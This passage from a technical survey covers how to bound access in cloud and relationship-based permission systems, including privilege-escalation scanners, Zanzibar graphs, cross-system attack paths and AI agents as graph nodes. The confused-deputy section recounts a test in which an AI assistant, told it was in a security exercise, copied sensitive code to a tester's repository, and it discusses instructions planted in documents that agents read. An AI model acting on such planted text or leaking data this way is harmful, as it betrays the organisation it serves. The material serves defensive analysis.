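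Searches across accounts took longer. The program took 26 seconds to find a two-step chain in a group of five accounts and about six and a half minutes in a group of 80. The abstract's figure of under a minute for detection in "tens of AWS accounts" is somewhat optimistic, since even ten accounts took 63 seconds.

The institution's security team also ran the program on about 100 accounts that were not yet in live use. The team made 141 requests, mostly asking which principals could read or change particular stored files or message queues. It left the starting principal open, so the program could report any principal in the account. The program found at least one path of up to ten steps for 99 requests and none for the other 42.

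About 60% of the paths had one step. Some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access, and the rest were ordinary misconfigurations that a single-request check would also have found. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of all the findings needed fixing. One finding involved a policy that someone had apparently copied from another account without changing the account number. Its deny statement named a role in the old account, so the role with the same name in the new account could do what the statement was supposed to prevent.

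Shevrin and Margalit also say that in all 42 cases without a result, the target really was unreachable. They don't explain how they established this, and they say when describing their method that an empty result is no proof. The short paths are also only weak evidence that long ones are rare, because a solver that stops at ten steps can't find an eleven-step path, and a program can't find a path that uses an action it doesn't model.

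### TAC's templates and rounds

Shevrin and Margalit wrote a separate formula for each action they modelled, a few dozen in total. TAC's designers went through more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 *templates* by hand. A template groups operations by the types of entity that permissions flow from and to, so one template can cover several operations.

TAC then searches without a solver. It starts with the entities in the account, the permissions each one holds, and the flows that are possible but not necessarily open. It applies two rules:

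1. If an entity holds a permission and an open flow leads from it to another entity, the other entity gets the permission too.
2. If the attacker's entity holds a permission that can open a flow, that flow opens.

The program applies these rules repeatedly until neither changes anything, a state called a *fixed point*. TAC reports an escalation if the attacker's entity holds the target permission in that state.

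The designers illustrate this with three permissions in an example modelled on the 2019 Capital One breach. According to the *SkyEye* paper by Nguyen and colleagues, a misconfigured web application firewall gave the Capital One attacker access to the credentials of a role attached to a virtual machine. The attacker used them to retrieve data from about 106 million customer records. In TAC's version, the attacker controls Service 1, and Role 1 holds the target permission:

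| Stage | What happens | Does Service 1 hold Perm 1, the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Service 1 holds Perm 3, and Role 1 holds Perm 1 and Perm 2 | No |
| Rule 2 | Perm 3 opens the flow from Role 1 to Service 1 | No |
| Rule 1 | Perm 1 and Perm 2 flow to Service 1 | Yes |

If Perm 2 could open another flow, the program would continue from there.

The rounds have to end because the program never removes an entity-permission pair it has recorded, and the number of possible pairs is finite. An account with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions has at most 251 × 2,826, or about 709,000, pairs. TAC analysed a real configuration of this size in under 40 seconds.

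But this speed depends on permissions never being removed. The two rules also cannot express explicit denials or conditions, so the program must resolve both earlier, when it works out who holds which permissions. Such a program would miss the route to the classified bucket unless it had templates for deleting the bucket's policy and for creating a role. Shevrin and Margalit's example would therefore be a useful test for TAC or any similar tool.

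BloodHound also evaluates policies before it searches, and the free AWS collector described in SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) follows the same order. If a step becomes possible only after someone edits a policy, the search can find it only if a rule already covers that edit and adds an edge for it.

### How much existing scanners miss

TAC's designers compared it with three public tools:

- PMapper, from the security firm NCC Group, draws a graph of users and roles and looks for chains in which one can sign in as the next.
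- Pacu, an attack-testing toolkit from Rhino Security Labs, checks for 21 known patterns of dangerous permissions.
- Cloudsplaining, from Salesforce, also compares policies with a fixed list.

They ran all four programs on 533 configurations, each of which contained an escalation. The table shows how many each program missed:

| Test set | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
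| 500 synthetic tasks | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 31 public tasks | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| 2 real configurations | Both | Both | Both | Neither |

The designers say PMapper missed escalations because it considers only chains of users and roles, which excludes permission delegation, code execution and credential takeover. Pacu and Cloudsplaining missed escalations that weren't on their lists. Each of the two real configurations contained a path of at least five steps, and none of the three tools could follow such a path across several categories.

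A clean report from one of these scanners is weak evidence that an agent's credential cannot be used to escalate privileges, because even the best of the three missed nearly a third of the known escalations on the public tasks.

### Testing the zero

TAC's own score is less informative as a false-negative rate than it seems, because the same researchers wrote the templates and built the synthetic tasks. They had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, invent organisations and plant an escalation in each. They based the model's instructions on AWS's documentation, earlier studies of escalation and all 31 public tasks. People then checked every step of every planted path.

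That check confirms that the escalations are real, but a test built this way contains only escalations that somebody already knew how to describe. The synthetic tasks partly derive from the public ones, although TAC's designers argue that their three test sets are independent. TAC used 206 of its 219 templates during the tests, which shows that the templates are useful but doesn't show which ones are missing.

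The most independent evidence comes from the real configurations, but there are only two, both from a cloud security startup. A tool that missed half of all real escalations would still have a one-in-four chance of finding both.

None of the tasks was a safe configuration, so the tests couldn't measure false positives. The designers say that all four tools have none by construction, because each reports an escalation only when it has a concrete path whose steps meet their documented conditions. Bishop Fox, the security firm that published the 31 tasks, compared assessment tools in *IAM Vulnerable* and found instead that no tool could identify every known path while removing every false positive. It added test cases for both kinds of error, which would check TAC's claim better than more guaranteed escalations.

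Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. PMapper did better than Cloudsplaining in TAC's tests, but in haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, Cloudsplaining found 20 of 32 paths and PMapper found 14. The other 25 paths came from the catalogue of cloud-audit, one of the scanners tested, so the 32 are the fairer comparison. Prowler, which wasn't in TAC's tests, found the most of those 32.

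Researchers also keep finding new escalations. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) announced a public catalogue of permission sets that allow escalation in AWS, with the prerequisites for each. Art and Maher (2026), in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*, put the number of these sets at 65 in January 2026. In a conference talk, Art (2026), the catalogue's author, reported finding more than a dozen new escalations with the help of AI and confirming each in a test environment.

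Some of these may already fit TAC's templates, since each template covers a type of flow rather than one specific path. Running TAC on them would be a fair test, because its designers couldn't have written the templates with these paths in mind. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes more than 100 deployable test environments, most of them for escalation, which would give a larger outside test than the 31 public tasks. TAC's designers accept they will have to add templates as AWS adds services.

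### When the analyst cannot see every policy

A second version of TAC works with partial information, since an outside auditor may not get the whole configuration. The customer chooses which entities to disclose. The program then queries whether a particular entity holds a particular permission, and the customer can decline to answer. A model trained by reinforcement learning selects the queries most likely to reveal an escalation.

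On the 500 synthetic tasks, this version missed 57% of the escalations when limited to 10 questions and 27% when limited to 100. It found both real escalations within 60 questions. These are good results for so little information, but this version counts only permissions the customer has confirmed. To get an upper bound, an auditor would have to treat every unanswered question as a yes, as with Zelkova's "unknown".

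### Searching for the cheapest attack

A third approach uses automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) represents an AWS account as a set of facts. Some facts describe the permissions an identity has over another identity or a data store. Others describe an identity's ability to add such permissions, for instance by attaching a policy to a group. The paper's program, CloudExploit, looks for the attack that takes the fewest actions.

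Besides administrator access, the program's attack goals include deleting data, copying sensitive data to a public bucket, and ransomware, which in this model means encrypting data and deleting the original. Across 14 commercial AWS configurations, the program found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of its six types of attack. Most of the attack paths had only two or three actions.

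The longest example in the paper had six steps. A user could switch into one role and from there into a second, which was allowed to attach an administrator policy to the first. Neither role was an administrator at the start, but the user could use the second to give the first administrator access and then switch back to it.

Kazdagli and colleagues prove that finding the shortest attack is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Suppose an attack needs 20 permissions spread over many roles, and an attacker can switch into any of those roles. Finding the smallest group of roles that together hold all 20 is a hard problem called *set cover*. An analyst who wants to bound an agent's authority doesn't need the smallest group and can just check whether all the roles together hold the 20 permissions, which is easy. The hardness result therefore doesn't conflict with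 TAC's fast search, which looks for any path.

The proof lets one identity combine the permissions of several roles, although the paper's main model allows each identity only one role in a plan. The combined version is safer for an upper bound, because an agent can hold credentials for several roles and use them in turn. But it can overstate what the agent can do, because each AWS request uses the permissions of one principal. If one role may read the encrypted payroll file and another may use its key, holding both credentials isn't enough to read the file.

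Of the 31 public tasks, CloudExploit found all 19 that involved services it models. Kazdagli and colleagues left out the other 12 to keep the problem small enough for the solver. CloudExploit therefore missed 39% of the full set, the same rate that TAC's designers measured for Cloudsplaining. It also found many more vulnerable users than PMapper, but the comparison is uneven because PMapper looks only for privilege escalation, while CloudExploit counted five other types of attack as well.

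The solver also ran out of memory on the larger configurations, one of which had nearly 65,000 roles. Kazdagli and colleagues therefore analysed each AWS account separately and split some accounts into groups of users. For each group, they kept everything that a breadth-first search could reach, so splitting an account this way should lose little. Analysing accounts separately is riskier, because a role in one account can often switch into a role in another. A user whose only route to the data ran between accounts would look safe in the analysis of either account.

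## Relationship-based permissions as a graph search

Cloud policies control who may open a storage bucket, but many applications have their own permissions that aren't in any cloud policy. In a document-sharing service, whether Dana can open a file may depend on who owns it, which folder it is in and which groups she belongs to. *Relationship-based access control* uses stored facts like these to decide whether to allow a request.

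*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known system of this kind, which decides access for Google's Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube. Google also built its cloud platform's permission system on top of it. At the time, Zanzibar stored more than two trillion facts and served over 10 million queries a second.

### Tuples and rewrite rules

Each fact is a *relation tuple*, which links an object, a relation and a user. The tuple doc:budget#viewer@dana records that Dana is a viewer of the budget. A tuple can name a set of users (a *userset*) instead of one person, so folder:plans#editor@group:analysts#member makes every member of the analysts group an editor of the plans folder. Group membership is recorded in the same kind of tuple, and one group can contain another.

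The prefixes doc, folder and group are *namespaces*. An application has to configure its namespaces before it can store tuples in them. The configuration lists the relations and can give each one a *rewrite rule* for working out its full set of users. A rule can draw on:

- the tuples stored for that relation
- another relation on the same object, so that a document's editors also count as viewers
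- a relation on a linked object, so that a document's viewers include the viewers of its parent folder

The rule combines these sets by union (users in any of them), intersection (users in all of them) or exclusion (users in one set but not another).

A single rule can replace a separate tuple for every document, so an analyst who exports only the tuples can miss access that the rules grant. Zanzibar's Read operation returns stored tuples without applying the rules, so a request for a document's viewers may return an empty list even if hundreds of people can open it. The analyst also needs the configurations that define the rules, which at Google had a median length of about 500 lines.

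*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) names SpiceDB and OpenFGA among the open systems with the same design that companies outside Google can use. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, OpenFGA implements Zanzibar's core operations but keeps its tuples in an ordinary database such as PostgreSQL. It also supports *conditions*, which make a tuple apply only in certain circumstances, such as before an expiry time. For an upper bound, an analyst should count a conditional tuple as present unless its condition can never hold again.

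### A check with five tuples

Suppose a company's summary-agent writes weekly summaries and files them in a folder called "plans". The application stores five tuples, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

| | Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | group:analysts#member@summary-agent | The agent belongs to the analysts group |
| 2 | folder:plans#editor@group:analysts#member | Analysts may edit the plans folder |
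| 3 | doc:roadmap#parent@folder:plans | The roadmap is in plans |
| 4 | doc:budget#parent@folder:plans | The budget is in plans |
| 5 | doc:salaries#parent@folder:payroll | The salary list is in payroll |

There are two rewrite rules. A folder's viewers include its editors, and a document's viewers include the viewers of its parent folder.

When the agent tries to open the budget, the application sends Zanzibar a *check*, which asks whether summary-agent is a viewer of doc:budget. Zanzibar works backwards from the document:

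1. No tuple names the agent as a viewer of the budget, but the rule for documents also counts viewers of the parent folder.
2. Tuple 4 gives the parent folder as plans.
3. The viewers of plans include its editors, who are the members of analysts (tuple 2).
4. The agent is a member of analysts (tuple 1), so the answer is yes.

A check on the salary list leads to the payroll folder. No tuple gives anybody access to that folder, so the answer is no.

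Pang and colleagues define a check recursively. Leaving rewrite rules aside, for a user *U* and a userset *S*:

CHECK(*U*, *S*) = (a tuple puts *U* in *S*) ∨ (a tuple puts some userset *S*′ in *S*, and CHECK(*U*, *S*′) is true)

This is the same as asking whether a path exists in a graph. Draw a node for every user and userset, and an arrow from A to B whenever everyone in A is also in B. The tuples supply some of the arrows and the rewrite rules supply the rest:

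summary-agent → group:analysts#member → folder:plans#editor → folder:plans#viewer → doc:budget#viewer

As long as the rules only add users, the check succeeds exactly when a path leads from the user to the userset, so a breadth-first search can perform it. All of this is direct authority, because the agent can open the budget without changing anything first.

### Rules that need more than one path

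Suppose the company makes the budget confidential, so that its viewers must be both viewers of the folder and members of a group called "cleared". The agent now needs a path to each set. A search that accepted an arrow from either set would wrongly report that the agent can read the budget when it has a path to only one, so the search must reach both sets before it counts the budget as readable. The search can still run until it finds nothing new, because adding a tuple never removes access.

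With exclusion, adding a relationship can remove access. If the budget's viewers are the folder's viewers except for members of "contractors", adding the agent to contractors takes away its access to the budget. The search has to find a path from the agent to the folder and check every route into contractors to confirm that the agent has no path there. *A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* handles such negative rules as an extension to policies written as logic programs.

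For an upper bound, the analyst should treat an exclusion like a denial in an AWS policy and ignore it if someone on a possible path could undo it, for instance by leaving the contractors group.

### Listing everything the agent can reach

The reverse query starts from the agent and follows the arrows forward. In the example, the search reaches the analysts group and the plans folder, then the roadmap and the budget, but not the salary list. This query suits an inventory of direct authority because whoever runs it doesn't have to guess which documents to ask about.

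The reverse query also takes more work than a check, which concerns one user and one object and can stop at the first path it finds. Notes from Brown University explain that Zanzibar can follow group memberships through a chain of lookups, each for one specific tuple, without listing a group's members. The reverse query can't stop early. If an agent belongs to 30 groups, each of which can view 20 folders of 200 documents, the answer may contain 120,000 documents, while a check on any one of them needs only a handful of lookups.

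Zanzibar sorts its stored tuples by object, so it can quickly find every tuple for a given document. Quickly finding every tuple that names a particular group as its subject requires another index, sorted by subject.

Zanzibar's Expand operation returns the users and groups with access to one object, but Pang and colleagues describe no operation that lists everything one user can access. OpenFGA adds one, called ListObjects. Analysts should check whether such a query limits the number of results or the running time, because a truncated list looks like a complete one.

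Google built an index called Leopard because following memberships one step at a time was too slow for groups with many layers or many subgroups. For each group, Leopard stores all the groups inside it, at any depth, and for each user it stores the groups that contain that user directly. A user is a member of a group if the user's list and the group's list share an entry.

Suppose the agent is in analysts, which is part of finance, which is part of all-staff. Leopard's list for all-staff already includes analysts, so one comparison shows that the agent belongs to all-staff. Leopard's median response took under 150 microseconds. However, adding or removing a single tuple can require tens of thousands of changes to the index. To list everything an agent can reach, one would want the reverse index, which maps each group to all the groups that contain it.

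### Out-of-date answers

Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's data around the world, and a copy may lag behind the latest changes. This can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Dana removes the analysts' access to the plans folder, and then Charlie adds a document about planned layoffs. If a server checks the new document against an old copy of the folder's tuples, the agent can read a document that Charlie added after Dana cut off the agent's access.

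Zanzibar prevents this with timestamps and a token called a *zookie*:

1. Every change to a tuple gets a timestamp, and a change that could have influenced another always has the earlier one.
2. When Charlie saves the document, the application obtains a zookie that encodes the current time and stores it with the document.
3. The application sends the zookie with every later check on that document.
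4. Zanzibar answers from tuples that are at least as recent as the zookie.

Every check on the layoffs document takes Dana's change into account because it came before Charlie's save. Zanzibar may use any copy of the data that is recent enough, so most checks can use one nearby.

The document's zookie doesn't protect older content in the same way. The budget's zookie predates Dana's change, so for a short time a server may check the budget against the old tuples and give the agent access. An application that must enforce the removal immediately can require later checks to use data at least as recent as Dana's change.

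Zanzibar's timestamps also let an analyst export all of a namespace's tuples as they stood at one moment, then use the Watch operation to get every later change in order. If the analyst merged tuples read at different times, the graph might contain a path that never existed or lack one that did.

### When an agent can write tuples

When an editor shares a document, the application writes a new tuple, so anyone who can share a document or add members to a group can change the graph. A Zanzibar namespace configuration specifies relations and storage settings but not which users may cause which tuples to be written, so the application must decide that.

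Sharing often gives the sharer no new access. If Dana can edit the budget and shares it with Lee, Lee gains access that Dana already had. Sharing by an agent still matters, because the agent could share the budget with an outsider. A badly written sharing rule can also expand the agent's own access.

Suppose the developers let anyone who can edit a folder share a document by placing it there. The application checks that the user is an editor of the folder but doesn't check the user's rights over the document. The summary-agent can edit plans, so it can have the application write this tuple:

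doc:salaries#parent@folder:plans

The salary list now has two parent folders. A document's viewers include the viewers of its parent folders, so the next time the agent tries to open the list, the check succeeds.

| | Without the sharing rule | With the sharing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the agent can view now | Roadmap, budget | Roadmap, budget |
| Check on the salary list | No | No |
| Documents the agent could come to view | Roadmap, budget | Every document in the application |

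Before the agent acts, both versions of the application have the same tuples and rewrite rules. Check and ListObjects use only these, so they return the same answers for both versions, and an analyst can't use them to find out which one the company runs. The analyst has to read the application's code or test its sharing feature. The developers could fix the rule by also requiring the user to be an editor of the document.

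To include sharing in the search, the analyst can add an arrow for each right to write tuples. Here, arrows would run from folder:plans#editor to the viewers of every document. For more complicated rules, the analyst can work in rounds, as TAC does for AWS, adding every tuple the agent may write and searching again until nothing changes.

The rounds must end if the agent can't create objects. If it can create folders, one imaginary folder can stand for all the new ones. Merging them may overstate the agent's access but won't understate it, provided the rules contain no exclusions. Cedar's analyser gives another kind of bound, but it covers every possible state of the data, so it would flag the salary list even without the sharing rule.

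### Research on who may change relationships

Most research on this question has been done outside Zanzibar-style systems. Gupta, Stoller and Xu (2011), in *Abductive Analysis of Administrative Policies in Rule-based Access Control*, ask whether a given group of users can together change a policy so that a particular user gains a particular permission, a problem they call *user-permission reachability*. Their algorithm can work out which starting facts would make the goal reachable, so it doesn't need every fact in advance. In the example, such an analysis might show that an agent can read the salary list if it can edit at least one folder, which would help an analyst who has the application's rules but not its tuples.

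*Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (2015) adds relationship-based permissions to an open-source medical records system. Its administrative actions can add or delete a relationship only if certain preconditions hold. The paper calls control over such changes "relatively unexplored" for relationship-based systems, although researchers had studied it widely for role-based ones. Stoller's *An Administrative Model for Relationship-Based Access Control* covers changes to every part of the policy, including the rules themselves. Controls on rule changes matter for agents that maintain software, because an agent that can edit a rewrite rule may open every document with one change.

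*Security Analysis of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2018) comes closest to addressing eventual authority. It models a relationship graph that changes over time and examines what access could exist in future states, but its results are initial and cover only a restricted version of the model.

These methods need the rules for changing relationships to be written out, but a company may have them only in its application code. *Generalized Mining of Relationship-Based Access Control* (Iyer and Masoumzadeh, 2019) proposes an algorithm that infers rules for how a relationship graph may change. Inferred rules can help an analyst who can't read the code, but they aren't a safe upper bound, because data on past changes may not reveal a change that the application permits but nobody has made. If no one had ever moved a document from payroll into another folder, the algorithm could easily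 miss the flaw in the sharing rule.

### Using relationship graphs to limit agents

OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* recommends giving agents their own entries in the graph, so they inherit access through the same hierarchy as people. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes a stricter arrangement in which an agent starts with no permissions and receives only those a task needs. An analyst can then run ListObjects on the agent's own identity, which is much easier than working out its share of a user's access.

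Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, go further and add limits on agents to an existing OpenFGA model without changing anyone else's access. An agent may view a folder only if it meets two requirements:

- A chain of delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the folder.
- The agent has an active session in a *scope*, such as a department, that covers the folder.

The combined rule is

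viewers = existing viewers ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a delegation chain from a viewer)

Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever this rule lets an agent view something, some person with permission to view it has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents. In their largest test, with about 786,000 tuples, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, 30% longer than without the limits.

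The proof covers one set of tuples and doesn't limit who may add another. Suppose Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives a second agent read access to a design document. If the document contains a malicious instruction to change the code, the second agent can't carry it out. But the planning agent may also delegate code access to a third agent, so the change could still happen if the second agent's report misleads the planning agent. Each permission check would be correct, and the delegation chain would still lead back to Alice. Her own permissions within the agents' scopes are therefore a safer bound than the permissions any one agent holds now.

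The published rules also have a gap when several people delegate to the same agent, because they link a session to an agent and a scope but not to the person the agent is working for. If Alice and Bob work in the same department and both delegate to an agent, the agent could use Bob's access during a session it started for Alice. The proof permits this because it requires only that some person with access has delegated to the agent. The analyst should therefore combine the access of everyone who has delegated to the agent, as with OAuth grants from several users.

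Researchers disagree about how well the Zanzibar design suits agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that it works for settled structures such as sharing and group membership, but doesn't natively model delegation chains that agents create at runtime. Ibrahim and Li address this by writing each delegation into the graph as it happens, with a median time of 4 to 10 milliseconds per update. They also describe a proposal by Potti in which a language model translates the user's prompt into OpenFGA tuples. An agent's permissions would then depend on how the model interprets the request, so a bound on those permissions would have to include every tuple the model might write.

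Recording the chains wouldn't show whether a sequence of permitted steps is acceptable. Surapani and colleagues point out that relationships can't express whether several steps together stay within an approved purpose. If the summary-agent may read the budget and send email, it can email the budget to a competitor, because each request passes its check. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a related problem, in which an agent combines several sources it may read into a result that nobody has authorized it to produce.

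The graph also covers only the systems that check it. For outside services such as Slack and Jira, OpenFGA suggests modelling the tools and resources that the agent can use, and limiting the agent to less than its external credential allows. That limit fails if the agent can read the Jira token, because it can then call Jira directly, and Jira doesn't check the tuples.

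## Joining separate systems and adding AI agents to the graph

An agent that finds a Jira token on its own machine can use it to access Jira, but a search limited to one system would miss that step. Steps between systems are common because companies connect their directory, cloud accounts, code hosting and office software.

Suppose a company gives an agent called docs-agent an account for correcting pages on its website. The analyst checks three systems for a way to the payroll files, which are in a cloud storage bucket:

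| System | What the analyst finds | Path to the payroll bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | docs-agent belongs to Web Editors, a group with no rights over other accounts | None |
| Code hosting | The web-editors team may change the repository that holds the website's code | None |
| Cloud | The website's build pipeline uses a role called site-deploy, which may read every bucket | None from docs-agent, which has no cloud account |

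Each finding is correct. However, the company's sign-on service copies the members of Web Editors into the web-editors team, and every change to the repository starts a build:

docs-agent → *member of* → Web Editors → *copied to* → web-editors team → *may change* → website repository → *builds run as* → site-deploy → *may read* → payroll bucket

A joined graph finds this path in one search, but an analyst with only separate tools can still find it by searching in rounds. After each search, the analyst looks up the accounts that the reached principals have in other systems and searches from those, until a round adds nothing new. One pass through each system may not be enough, because a path can leave the directory, cross the cloud and come back.

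### Where the systems connect

With single sign-on, one service such as Okta signs employees in to many applications. Anyone who controls an employee's Okta account can usually open all of them. An attacker may not need the password, because the browser keeps a session cookie as proof that the person has already signed in. Hulme (2025), in *Mapping Mayhem*, describes a case from SpecterOps' customer work in which attackers took Okta cookies from a MacBook and gained privileged roles in AWS and the code-hosting service GitHub. A graph that records only Windows logins would not include the first step, so the analyst also needs arrows from each computer to the web accounts people use on it.

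Many companies copy accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID. If they copy passwords as well, someone who resets a user's password in Active Directory can soon sign in to the cloud as that user. A reset in Entra ID gives control of the user's Active Directory account only if the company also copies password changes back.

Build pipelines run code automatically when a developer changes a repository. Many sign in to the cloud through OpenID Connect, a standard in which the code-hosting service gives each build a signed token that names its repository. The cloud role's trust policy lists the repositories it accepts. This avoids storing a secret, but anyone who can change an accepted repository can act as the role. If the policy accepts all of the company's repositories, write access to even the least important one is enough. According to Hulme, overly broad OpenID Connect settings made the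 GitHub and AWS steps in the MacBook case possible.

A pipeline's own role may look harmless but still provide an indirect route to production. In an example from Kohler (2026), *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, a build identity in a development account cannot administer production, but it can edit a Lambda function that runs under a stronger role. That role can switch into a deployment role in another account, which leads to production.

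Secrets also connect systems that have no formal link. Help Net Security's *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (2026) relays a security vendor's hypothetical example. An attacker uses a password from an old configuration file to enter an administration portal, exploits a flaw in the portal to run code on its server, and uses credentials on that server to open a payments database. A permission graph could show the two sets of credentials as arrows but not the flaw, because no permission setting records a software bug.

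Arrows for secrets are hard to collect. Shamir says that BloodHound's collector for Microsoft's agents doesn't read credentials or the contents of Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the graph can show who may open a vault but not which accounts its secrets unlock. The analyst has to ask the vault's owner which accounts those are. For AI assistants, a scanner called AIHound searches 29 tools for exposed keys and tokens and exports the results to BloodHound. It includes queries that detect the same secret in several places.

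### Matching accounts and naming edges

Before joining two graphs, the analyst needs a reliable identifier for every node. Accounts that share a name can be merged into one node, as in the directory graph, and Robbins also rules out email addresses, hostnames and numbers that count up from zero. The identifiers that systems use internally are safer, as long as they stay the same between collections. If a collector generated new random identifiers on each run, it would add another copy of the same account every time.

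These identifiers prevent mix-ups, but each system issues its own, so they don't show that an Okta account and a directory account both belong to Dana. The analyst needs a record that links the two accounts. Entra ID, for instance, stores the original security identifier on accounts it copies from Active Directory. Without such a record, the analyst may have to match accounts by email address, although companies sometimes give a former employee's address to somebody new.

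Non-human identities, such as service accounts and AI agents, must also be matched across systems, and many have no email address to match. Hulme reports SpecterOps' figure of 20 such identities for every human user.

A wrong match between accounts in two systems adds a false path to the graph, and a missed match leaves out a real one. If the sign-on service has 4,000 accounts and the analyst can match 3,700 of them to the directory, the other 300 need an explanation. They may belong to contractors who have no directory account, or the matching may have failed. An analyst who wants an upper bound on access should link doubtful pairs and mark the links as unconfirmed.

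Dana's accounts should stay separate nodes joined by directed edges, because control may pass in only one direction. BloodHound has one edge type for each direction between Active Directory and Entra ID, *SyncedToEntraUser* and *SyncedToADUser*.

An edge's name should include the system it comes from. Robbins suggests *AWS_MemberOf* for group membership in AWS because BloodHound already uses *MemberOf* for Active Directory, where groups can contain other groups, unlike in AWS. Separate names also let the analyst leave out one system's edges and search again to see whether a path depends on them.

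The last step is to check that the new edges form paths. Every node in the middle of a path needs an edge in and an edge out, both pointing in the direction control passes. If a collector drew an edge from site-deploy to the website repository because the role "belongs to" its pipeline, the graph would look connected, but the search from docs-agent would stop at the repository. A simple test is to pick a developer known to deploy the website and confirm that the search finds the route.

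BloodHound users have two more reasons to run this test. They can upload their own nodes and edges, but SpecterOps says that path searches follow only the edge types marked as traversable in an accompanying definition file. Without that file, the edges appear in the graph, but searches ignore them. Also, according to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Edges*, post-processing deletes and rebuilds certain built-in edge types. An analyst who uploads an *AdminTo* edge directly will lose it, and has to upload the local group memberships that produce it instead. In both cases, a search could return "no path found" even though the analyst has the right data.

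### What BloodHound can join

SpecterOps released the upload feature, OpenGraph, with BloodHound 8.0 in July 2025. Until then, BloodHound covered Active Directory, Entra ID and Azure, and the paths between them. OpenGraph lets anyone add another system, and Hulme mentions GitHub, Microsoft's SQL Server and the data platform Snowflake. In March 2026, SpecterOps announced extensions for Okta, GitHub and Macs in the commercial edition. Extensions for AWS and Microsoft's agents followed in July.

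AWS has more than 200 services. Kohler says the AWS extension models ten of them, with more than 150 kinds of relationship between over 20 types of resource. These ten are where SpecterOps most often sees attackers gain privileges or move between systems. Kohler also says that a path can cross between platforms only where the connecting relationships "are present and modeled".

Hulme describes one of SpecterOps' own cases, in which an attack began with an ordinary directory account, used a misconfigured certificate type, and went through System Center Configuration Manager, Microsoft's software for managing company computers, before taking over a cloud session. In August 2025, SpecterOps (2025) still listed Configuration Manager among the technologies it was working to add to BloodHound, so BloodHound's standard model at the time would probably have missed that part of the path.

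Volunteers have written extensions for other products, including the password manager 1Password and the automation tool Ansible. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* warns that nobody has audited this code for accuracy, so before relying on an extension, an analyst should create a known path and check that the extension finds it.

### Agents as nodes and the confused deputy

An agent's node needs arrows to every identity it can act as. It also needs arrows from everyone who can affect what it does, because an agent may act for people who couldn't make the same request themselves.

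Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The access check passed because it tested only the compiler's permission.

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler, because almost any text it reads could contain an instruction. In a test by the security firm Mandiant, described in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), testers told a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to that repository. GitHub was an approved site, and the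 assistant had permission to read the code.

The testers supplied the token, so an inventory of the assistant's credentials made that morning would not have included it. To get an upper bound, an analyst has to assume that anyone who can send an agent text may also give it credentials. For data leaks, that means assuming the agent can write to every outside service it can contact.

People can affect an agent in different ways:

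- Someone who can edit its instructions or tools can largely decide what it does.
- Someone who can invoke it can ask it to do things.
- Someone who can write to a document, mailbox or web page that it reads may be able to slip in an instruction.

BloodHound's agent extension covers parts of the first two. In Shamir's example, a low-privileged employee is allowed to use a Copilot Studio agent that runs on its maker's credentials, so the employee can reach the maker's cloud resources. If the agent is open to the public, anyone with the link can reach them too. The agent may also start an automated workflow that starts another, each with its own stored connections, and by then the employee's permissions may not affect whether access is granted. Relationships between agents in Microsoft's Foundry are still under development.

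Shamir's list of modelled relationships doesn't include who can write to the sources an agent reads. The analyst has to add this by listing every source and using the earlier cloud and relationship searches to find who may write to each.

Limiting the agent to the requesting user's permissions solves part of the problem, because an employee who asks it for a payroll file gets no more access than they already had. But if the employee asks the agent to summarise a document that somebody else wrote, an instruction in the document could still lead the agent to misuse the employee's access.

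### Parisel's influence graph

One agent can affect another in the same way. If summary-agent writes reports that a second agent reads, its eventual authority may include some of what the second agent can do. Parisel's graph of such influences has an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold:

1. U can write to a resource that V can read, or the two can communicate directly.
2. An influence value for the pair reaches a threshold that the company sets.

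The influence value depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. Parisel arranges resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root (depth 0), divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2, and so on. The *lowest common ancestor* of two resources is the smallest branch that contains both. If its depth is *D*, the distance between the resources is

2^−(2*D* + 1)

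| Smallest branch that contains both | *D* | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 1/2 |
| One division | 1 | 1/8 |
| One department | 2 | 1/32 |
| One team | 3 | 1/128 |

Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of 4, so sensitivity can never make a pair within one division score higher than a pair that spans the company.

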